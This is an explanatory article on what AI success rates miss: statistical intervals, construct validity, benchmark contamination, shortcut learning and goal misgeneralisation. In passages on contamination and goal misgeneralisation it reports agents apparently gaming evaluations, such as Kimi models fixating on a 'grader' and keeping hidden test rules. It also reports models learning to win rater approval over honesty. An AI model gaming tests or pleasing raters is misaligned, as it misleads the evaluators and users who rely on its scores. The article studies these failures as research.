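# What success rates miss in judging AI systems: generalisation, guarantees and what users want

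## What a success rate records and what it leaves out

A success rate is the share of test cases on which an AI system does what its testers count as success. It is the most common measure of how good a system is. Developers publish success rates when they release a model, researchers use them to argue that a method works, and buyers use them to compare products. The test cases usually come from a benchmark, a fixed collection of problems that many groups run on many systems. One benchmark may consist of school mathematics problems and another of faults in real software. Others test agents, systems that use software tools as well as write text, on tasks such as changing a flight booking.

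People usually test an AI system to learn how it will do on work it has not yet met. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, treats prediction as central to evaluation, since anyone who calls a system fit for its purpose is predicting that it will perform acceptably in future. Whether a success rate is a sound basis for that prediction depends on facts that the percentage does not contain.

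### How testers arrive at the percentage

Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the shop's policy, and pays or declines the refund. To test the agent, the manager first defines the task as handling refund requests that arrive by email. The manager then picks 100 requests at random from last month's inbox to serve as instances, or concrete cases of the task. The agent attempts each request once. Finally, the manager applies a success criterion, the rule that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. In this test, the sum paid must equal the sum that a member of staff worked out beforehand. A short program, called an automated grader, can compare the two sums.

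Each attempt $x_i$ scores 1 or 0, and the success rate is the average over the $n$ attempts:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

If the agent succeeds on 80 of the 100 requests, its success rate is 80%.

Burden describes the same procedure in more general terms. A task is a set of instances, and a separate distribution specifies how often each instance turns up. The system may respond differently each time it is given the same instance, so its performance on that instance is an average, perhaps 0.95 for a plain request and 0.3 for a muddled one. The success rate estimates the mean of these averages, weighted by how often each instance turns up, so it depends on the mix of cases as well as on the system.

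### What the margin of error covers

A different hundred requests would have given a somewhat different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger population that nobody has seen in full. The aim is then to estimate the average score over that population. For scores of 0 and 1, the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true average, is $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$. For the refund agent, this is 0.04. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 72% to 88%.

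That recipe relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent draws come to follow a bell curve. Small tests do not supply enough draws. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of between 3 and 100 questions, with known true success rates, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the truth. On the small tests the textbook interval did so much less often than advertised. It also fails visibly at the extremes: for a system that gets 20 questions out of 20 right, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the one that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

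$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 80 successes in 100 attempts, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 71% to 87%, close to the textbook answer. For 20 successes in 20, it gives 84% to 100%, which is far more sensible than the textbook answer. If the manager repeated the test many times with fresh requests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true success rate.

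All this assumes that the requests are independent of one another, which they often are not. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong, and when Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled. If the shop's 100 requests came from 20 customers with five requests each, and the agent either succeeded on all five or failed on all five, the manager would effectively have only 20 observations, and the interval would widen to between 58% and 92%.

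A larger test narrows the interval. For example, 800 successes in 1,000 independent requests would give 77% to 82%. But the interval still covers only the agent's success rate on further requests of the same kind, judged by the same criterion. Some published margins don't apply even to those further requests. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards agency released in February 2026, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The interval for the wider universe is larger because it has to allow for chance in which questions the benchmark's makers picked. Using data from 22 language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots), NIST found that two models could differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe.

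### What stays open however large the test

The interval does not show how the agent will do on other kinds of request, whether it will handle every request properly, or whether the criterion for success was the right one.

A change in the mix of requests can change the success rate considerably. Suppose 70 of the 100 requests were routine and the agent settled 68 of them, while the other 30 were disputes and it settled 12. If disputes grew to half of all requests, the same agent would succeed on about 69%, below the bottom of the interval. Success is even harder to forecast on kinds of request that were absent from last month's inbox, such as messages in another language. Testing everything in advance is seldom possible because, as Burden points out, the number of test cases needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways in which instances vary. Testing ten requests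 for every combination of five languages, six reasons for return and four payment methods would take 1,200 requests.

An average also does not show which requests failed. The 20 failures might be small underpayments that staff can put right, or large refunds to fraudsters. Burden asks how to judge a chess program that could beat the world champion but lose to an amateur. Its win rate might be excellent, but few people would simply call it "good at chess". Even after 100 successes in 100 requests, the lower end of Wilson's interval is about 96%, so a shop with 10,000 requests a month could still have about 370 failures a month. And because the agent attempted each request only once, the manager does not know whether it would get the same request right a second time.

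The grader only compares the amount the agent paid with the correct amount, so an agent that pays the right amount scores 1 even if its reply quotes another customer's home address.

### An old complaint, and the answer that made success rates dominant

Researchers worried about generality long before today's benchmarks existed. In *We Need Better Standards for AI Research*, a president's message to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, McCarthy (1984) described what he called the "Look, ma, no hands" syndrome, in which a paper reports only that a computer has done something no computer did before. In the typical case, a doctoral thesis, the author describes a general class of problems, then a program, then its results on sample problems, often only one. The reader may suspect that the author tuned the program to the sample and does not know whether it would solve anything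 else.

McCarthy wanted authors to state how general their programs were, and students to look for simple examples that a program ought to solve but doesn't. He also offered to test programs that purported to understand English. He would give the builder an alphabetical list of the words in a news story and in some questions about it. The builder would prepare the system and describe its limitations before seeing the story and the questions. The test would show how many questions the system could answer and how well its builder understood its limits. Almost no modern benchmark records that understanding. McCarthy valued identifying a mechanism, and showing that it is necessary or sufficient for some class of problems, above any impressive performance on samples. His example was alpha-beta, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that cannot affect its choice. Without it, the number of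 positions to examine is sometimes the square of the number with it.

By the late 1980s, methodologists had turned such complaints into checklists. They wanted researchers to say whether the test examples differed in kind or only in detail, whether a program did as well on examples its builders had not used for debugging, and who had decided what counted as good performance.

The field adopted something narrower than this, and it worked well. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) reports that American funding for speech and language research dried up after the AI boom of the late 1970s, and that Charles Wayne restarted it in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. Church and Hestness think no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time. This programme grew into the common task framework, which Donoho describes in *50 Years of Data Science* as having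 three parts: public training data, competitors with the same prediction task, and a referee who scores each entry on test data the competitors cannot see. He credits the framework with the success of predictive modelling. Doddington (1992) reported a similar view within the American defence research agency's programme, where people thought objective evaluation and shared data had done a great deal for speech recognition. Neither account compares progress under the framework with progress without it, but both come from people who knew the work closely.

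A hidden test set with hundreds of instances largely answers McCarthy's suspicion, because nobody can tune a program to examples they have not seen. Competitors cannot choose flattering cases or grade their own work, so a sceptical funder has little to dispute. The scores also put every system on one scale. A test can be expensive to build, but an automated grader can then score each new system at little further cost. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimated cost of $2 million for CUAD, a set of 510 legal documents annotated by law students and checked by lawyers.

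A plain success rate is usually enough to rank systems on one test. Burden accepts that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50%, but he objects that neither figure shows how able either system is, since the test may have consisted of trivial or very hard instances. The shop's manager is better placed than most readers of benchmark results, having drawn the instances from the work the agent will do. The 80% figure is a good guide as long as the mix of requests stays the same, staff agree on the correct sums, and an occasional failure is tolerable.

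### Whether the test measures the ability

Most benchmark results are used to support a claim about a broader ability, as when developers describe a model's success on a set of puzzles as "reasoning". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set it out in 1955 for tests of "constructs", which are traits that nobody can observe directly. Burden illustrates the danger of using a test made for one kind of subject on another by imagining a dog that takes a human intelligence test. The dog scores zero, in part because it cannot read, so its score is little evidence of how clever it is.

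One way to check validity is to compare scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other (convergent validity). Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography or history quiz (discriminant validity). If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, the scores may reflect only a general ability to do well on benchmarks. A standard model for such comparisons is $x = Lf + e$, where $x$ is the list of a system's benchmark scores, $f$ its hidden capabilities, $L$ the weight of each capability in each benchmark, and $e$ the part of the scores that the capabilities do not explain.

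Correlations alone may not be enough to establish what a benchmark measures. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that a word like "reasoning" has a defensible meaning for a language model only within a theory that links it to other capabilities and so constrains which scores to expect. This standard is demanding, and current practice falls well short of much weaker ones.

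*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence on current practice. It reviews papers on language model benchmarks, drawn from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out the plainly irrelevant ones to leave 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. Of these, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of them a reader could not tell a real difference between two models from luck.

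The benchmarks' sampling was weak too. The refund agent's interval is valid because the manager drew the requests at random, but only 7.0% of the benchmarks relied on random sampling alone, and 12.3% consisted entirely of data that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict success on problems with harder numbers.

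The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and for most papers it relies on one main reviewer's reading. Where two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was moderate. In the review, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, though they suspect that leaked questions have raised scores over time. They doubt its use as a measure of logical reasoning. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices for valid evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

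Part of the explanation may be what the field rewards. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) annotated 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, recording every quality that each paper presented as a merit. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and quantitative evidence in 85%, while 68% mentioned no societal need the work might serve and 98% did not mention possible harm. Performance consistently meant correctness averaged over instances with equal weight, which is how a success rate is calculated, and none of the papers discussed whether equal weights were appropriate. The sample is small, deliberately made up of influential papers, and older than the current generation of language models, so the percentages describe work the field treated as exemplary at the time, not its average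 output today.

Generalisation, meaning success on instances or tasks unlike those used to build the system, was a stated merit in 89% of the papers. Authors typically demonstrated it by reporting good performance on several datasets. Birhane and colleagues found that these authors rarely justified their choice of datasets or gave reasons to expect the same results elsewhere.

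## Why success on familiar tasks may not carry over to new ones

Good scores on several datasets are the usual evidence that a system generalises, but they can mislead. The test questions may have been in the system's training data. The system may rely on a clue that gives the right answer only in the test data. Two systems with the same test score may behave differently when conditions change. An agent may pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

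### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from text gathered across the web, and most benchmarks are public, so test questions or answers can end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists four ways it happens. Developers may collect the benchmark's own files, or they may collect blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce the questions. The questions and answers used in later stages of training may include test items or close copies. Some practitioners may also add test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. Models can also find answers during a test. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web, and according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), a model taking it can come across leaked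 answers in its search results.

Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so they look for indirect evidence of what it contains. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the results contained the correct answer and much of the question's wording. This shows that the questions were available, but not that any model trained on them. The researchers also hid a word of each question, or the text of a wrong option, and asked six models to fill it in. They concluded that the models had memorised 72.5% of the questions on average. That figure is probably much too high, since a fluent reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Their estimate that contamination raised scores by 3 to 5 points is no more reliable. They multiplied each category's accuracy by its share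 of flagged questions and then by 0.4, rather than measuring the effect.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) has much stronger evidence. It covers 20 benchmarks and four base models, which are language models that can continue a text but have not been further trained to be assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, complete with answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this in the original order for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and even reproduced the misspelling "examble". None of these questions was in the prompt, so the training data is by far the most likely source. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer.

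The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

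ERNIE falls from first place to last. The correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions unaided. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100 to 3.66, which surely understates its ability to program. The correction can also be too mild, since a model may have trained on a question without reciting it word for word. For example, ERNIE's leak rate is only 6.1% on HumanEval+, which reuses HumanEval's problems with more thorough checks and its own reference solutions. The DeepSeek and Tencent models lose less than 1.5 points each, so as far as this probe can show, leaked questions contributed little to their averages.

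Agents' work can also show traces of hidden tests. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to carry out on a computer and checks the results with tests they cannot see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but does not specify the singers' ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, listed all four ranges used in the hidden tests when prompted to list its instructions. An automatic judge found unstated rules like these in the model's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives contamination as one reason for dropping a coding benchmark that the company helped to create.

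### How much leaked questions raise a score

Measuring the effect of leaked test questions requires comparing a model that saw them with one that didn't. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. With up to ten copies, the models did about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions without learning how to find them. These models had at most 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards, and they solved almost nothing without leaks. A model with some mathematical skill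 might learn something more general from leaked solutions.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that longer training on fresh text after the leak reduced its effect. More randomness in the model's choice of words also reduced it. At 1,000 copies, raising the randomness setting from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect on tasks that no amount of skill could solve. Singh built 2,048 small tasks in Python or the database language SQL. Each leaves one value open, such as the threshold in a filter, and offers four candidates. The right one comes from a private list, and nothing in the task reveals it, so a model that has not seen the list will be right about 25% of the time. Singh then trained two adapters, small add-ons that modify a model's behaviour, for each model and language. One adapter learned the answers to half of the tasks and the other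 learned the rest, while both received the same unrelated material. Every task therefore has a score from an adapter that saw its answer and from one that did not, and the effect of exposure is the average difference over the tasks $f$ in a set $F$:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\left(\bar{Y}_f^{\text{exposed}} - \bar{Y}_f^{\text{unexposed}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{Y}_f$ is the success rate over 16 attempts at the task. Each task is compared with itself, so easy tasks cannot distort the result.

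Exposure to the answers raised success by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, and all four 95% intervals excluded zero. Gemma 4 31B gained most on SQL, while the smaller Mistral 7B gained most on Python, so no single correction would suit every model and test. The figures don't estimate how much ordinary leaks from the web add to a score, because each adapter saw each answer dozens of times in training devoted largely to those answers. Singh also trained only one adapter for each combination.

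The gains were almost unchanged after rewording, at 3.21 to 10.31 points, and were still 2.80 to 5.60 points after Singh renamed the tables and fields. This differs from the result for MATH because the two sets of models had memorised different things. The models in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment had to reproduce long solutions, and changing the problem disrupted their recall. Singh's adapters only had to link a code in the task to a value, and the reworded tasks kept the code. A tester who rewords a benchmark and sees no drop in scores therefore cannot conclude that leaks had no effect. A drop would not prove that leaks had raised the scores either, since models can be sensitive to wording for other reasons.

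### Clues that work only in the test set

A system that has never seen the test questions can still succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a developer trains a program to find cows in photographs, and the program learns to report a cow wherever it detects grass. If 95% of the cows in the test photographs stand on grass, it finds 95% of them. On a farm where only 20% of the cows stand on grass because most are kept in barns, it finds 20%. Grass is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test set but not elsewhere. A program that recognised cows by their shape might also have found 95% in the test photographs, so the developer could not tell the two programs apart by their scores.

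Robert Geirhos and colleagues described this problem as "shortcut learning" in 2020. According to the summary in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), their point was that many programs can do well on data like their training data, but only some solve the problem in the intended way.

Sometimes a shortcut scores higher than the intended solution. D'Amour and colleagues cite a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that was not in the photograph, so a program that ignored the ink would have scored lower on the test. In a clinic, the program would help to make the diagnosis before anyone had drawn the ink. A hospital that chose the program with the highest success rate would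 therefore get one that relied on a mark that was not there yet.

### How far the error rate can rise

A simple inequality limits how much harm a change in the mix of cases can do. Let $P$ be the distribution of cases in the test and $Q$ the distribution in use, where a case includes its correct answer. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the shares that $P$ and $Q$ give to any group of cases $A$:

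$$d(P,Q) = \max_{A}\,|P(A) - Q(A)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. The cases that the system gets wrong form one such group, and their share cannot grow by more than the largest difference for any group. Hence

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{error on old data} + d(P,Q)$$

For example, a system with a 5% error rate could be wrong on up to 35% of new cases if the distance is 0.3. For the cow detector, the share of cows on grass falls from 95% to 20%, so the distance is 0.75 and the limit on its error rate is 80%. The detector reaches exactly that rate on the farm, so no stricter limit could hold for every system. When disputes grew from 30% to 50% of the refund agent's requests, the distance was 0.2 and the limit was 40%, but the agent failed on only about 31%.

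The limit is usually too loose to be reassuring, because the distance counts every difference between old and new cases, including those that don't affect the system. If the farmer buys a camera that takes slightly larger pictures, none of the new photographs could have come from the old distribution. The distance is then 1, and the inequality allows an error rate of 100%, even if the program does as well as before.

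The distance is also hard to measure. The shop's manager can count disputes, but customers word their messages so differently that two samples from the same inbox may share almost none. Comparing the samples directly would suggest a distance near 1 when the true distance is 0. Anyone with enough labelled cases from the new setting can test the system on them instead of relying on the inequality. The inequality is more useful when somebody knows in advance that the change will be small. If 99% of requests will come from the old mix and 1% from a new market, the agent's error rate can rise by at most one percentage point.

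### Programs that tie and then diverge

If the developer trained the cow detector a second time, the new version might rely on shape instead of grass. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data produce two different programs. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many programs that do equally well on test data drawn from the same source as the training data. They compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. Developers who look only at the test score end up with an arbitrary one of these programs.

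Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random starting point. On the standard test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The copies that did slightly better on clean photographs were not reliably better on damaged ones, so the standard test score was almost no use for choosing among them.

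Still, all the copies did badly on pixelated images. Each lost far more accuracy than the difference between the best and worst copies, so a developer who happened to pick the best one would still have had a poor classifier. The spread also depended on the kind of damage, and was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness. But overall accuracy can hide how often copies disagree on individual images. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of the photographs on average. For the same kinds of object in ImageNet, they disagreed on about 25%.

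D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten versions of a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions varied more in accuracy on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar types of camera, but the reliability of their probabilities differed markedly for the new type. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but the extra variation was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). A clinic that relied on the standard test would not know how well its version would work with the new camera. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, so the numbers can't be assumed to hold for current systems. However, the mechanism does not depend on the models' age, and a much larger image model in the same study, trained on about 300 million images, also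 showed it.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also keep all its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong purpose. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the agent's apparent goal matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares it to shortcut learning, with the agent's goal as the shortcut.

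*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of the problem named in its title. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The player starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right. Its success rate in training could not reveal this, because an agent that had learned to seek the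 coin would have had the same rate.

After the coin moves, a low score shows that something is wrong but not what. The agent might have lost its way, or it might be heading somewhere else with great skill. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to separate these possibilities. Let $\tau$ now stand for the sequence of situations and actions in one game. One can ask how probable that sequence is if the player pursues some goal $R$, and how probable it is if the player follows some fixed pattern $d$ that serves no goal:

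$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each goal or pattern is beforehand. By their definition, an agent shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward is low in the new setting and $p_{\text{agent}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{device}}$. They calculated these probabilities explicitly for a simple grid world. For CoinRun, they instead counted how often the agent died or got stuck and how often it reached the end without the coin.

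A middling success rate can hide the problem by looking like partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often a player picks up the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50%. The difference could be because the first agent was better at dodging obstacles.

More varied training can fix this problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. But in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese was spread over quite a large region in training. Nobody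 has a general rule for how much variety is enough.

One way to use variety well is to train more on situations where the agent has the most to gain. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measures this by regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned. An agent that runs past a misplaced coin has high regret on that level, so the method selects such levels for further training. Selecting the levels with the lowest reward can fail, because some levels offer little reward to any agent. Both approaches require a game designed so that the coin can be out of place.

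Researchers cannot easily predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in 108 maze agents. They trained each agent to seek one object, or one object and then another, and tested it on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Preference scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the rest. Agents trained in two stages were also still drawn to features that had earned reward in the first. An agent could therefore do well on its latest task while keeping a preference from an earlier one, which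 a test of the latest task would not reveal. Developers also train language models in stages, but these models may not behave like small maze agents.

An early case in a language model was harmless. Google DeepMind (2022) gave its model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each of which required asking for two unknown values first. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that Gopher asked a needless question even when given an expression with no unknowns. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question, whether or not it needed the answer.

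The same ambiguity could matter more when people train a model by rating its answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when training fits two goals equally well, it may produce an agent with the wrong one. A model may learn to give the answers its raters would approve of instead of honest ones, even if every rating in training was correct, because the two differ only on questions the raters would get wrong. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often.

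Recent agents have behaved in ways that fit this description. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology benchmarking company LatchBio, examines records of Kimi K3 at work. It reports that the model constantly referred to a "grader", even on tasks that had none, and spent much of its effort guessing what the test's author wanted. Its coding scores rivalled those of the strongest models, but on most of the biology tests it performed like the older Claude Opus 4.6. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit of Kimi K3.1 by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker. When they edited a Terminal-Bench task to contradict one of its hidden rules, the model kept applying the old rule. Kimi K3.1 may have learned to satisfy graders instead of users, but memorised test content would explain its behaviour just as well.

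The effects of training can also spread further than developers intend, or not as far. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) links goal misgeneralisation to cases in which further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, made a language model behave badly on many others. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar to o4-mini on documents meant to encourage good behaviour. The benefit did not carry over to more realistic tests with chats and agents.

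Methods for catching a wrong goal during a long task are still weak. One candidate is the process reward model, a program that scores each step of an agent's work as well as the result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, points out that the evidence for these programs comes mainly from mathematics, where each step can be checked separately. That evidence does not show that they would detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal over many steps. In CoinRun, a program that scored each jump by whether it cleared the obstacle would have passed nearly all of them.

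## How generalisation is measured

Langosco and colleagues found the CoinRun agent's mistake only because they moved the coin. Any test of generalisation has to change something. The smallest change is to write new questions of the same kind, and the largest is to set tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

### New questions from the old recipe

By 2019, image classifiers' scores had risen steadily for years on the same few test sets. This may have been because the classifiers had become better at recognising objects, or just because their designers had tuned them to those particular photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, tested existing classifiers on new photographs, collected by repeating the procedure that had produced two of the test sets, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14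 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

But the classifiers stayed in largely the same order, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test sets went with more than one extra point on the new ones. If tuning had caused the fall, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because their designers had seen the most results on the old photographs. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, despite being collected in the same way, and that even this small difference was enough to lower the classifiers' accuracy.

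Hugh Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on language models in 2024. They had people write more than a thousand new problems that matched the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, probably because they had trained on the old ones or on close copies. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets, so their GSM8K scores were a good guide to how well they solved new problems. Such scores would be unreliable for Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which could recite 80% of GSM8K.

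### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues had noticed that old and new scores lay almost on a straight line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern in many other settings. They tested more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar ones in its training data. They measured each model's accuracy on data from its original source and on data from elsewhere, then plotted one against the other.

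Percentages cannot follow a straight line for ever, because they stop at 100%. Miller and colleagues therefore stretched both scales near the ends. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, the relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the same for every model in the comparison. Suppose that $a = -0.5$ and $b = 1$. A model with 84% on the old test would then get 69% on the new one, and a model with 98% would get 94%. The better model leads by 14 points on the old test and by 25 on the new one, much as in Recht and colleagues' results.

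The line often fit the scores very closely. In the table below, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the new scores (on the stretched scale) that the line accounts for, so a perfect fit has an $R^2$ of 1.

| Original data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | New photographs, same recipe | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs, same recipe | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Old photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
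| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animals photographed by automatic cameras | Other cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Animals photographed by automatic cameras | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it only along the line. In most of these experiments, systems with the same score on the old data performed similarly on new data, though the total variation inequality would allow large differences.

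This is the best argument for using ordinary success rates. A buyer can often choose the best of several systems by their standard test scores, even if the buyer's own data come from a different source. Those scores are less useful for judging whether a system will be right 90% of the time on the buyer's data, since its accuracy there may be much lower. The relationship between the two scores is unknown until somebody has tested several models on the new data. After that, anyone can estimate the next model's score on those data from its standard test score.

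The line also doesn't help in choosing between models with nearly equal scores. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50 all fell at practically the same point on any line, so it could not have shown which would do best on pixelated photographs. Miller and colleagues mostly compared models whose scores were much further apart.

Some changes of data produce no clear line. In the Camelyon17 dataset, models have to tell whether images of tissue samples contain a tumour, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models that were right 95% of the time on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than a coin toss, to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Heavily altering the training images, a standard way to make models less sensitive to such differences, reduced but did not eliminate it.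 Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs also broke the pattern, although adding fog did not. Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which the outcome depends on how the new conditions change the way features vary together, but it is only a starting point, and nobody can yet reliably predict whether a line will hold.

### When a higher score goes with worse generalisation

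The line can even slope downwards, so the models with the best scores on familiar data do worst on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this effect by combining wrong labels in the training data with features irrelevant to the task.

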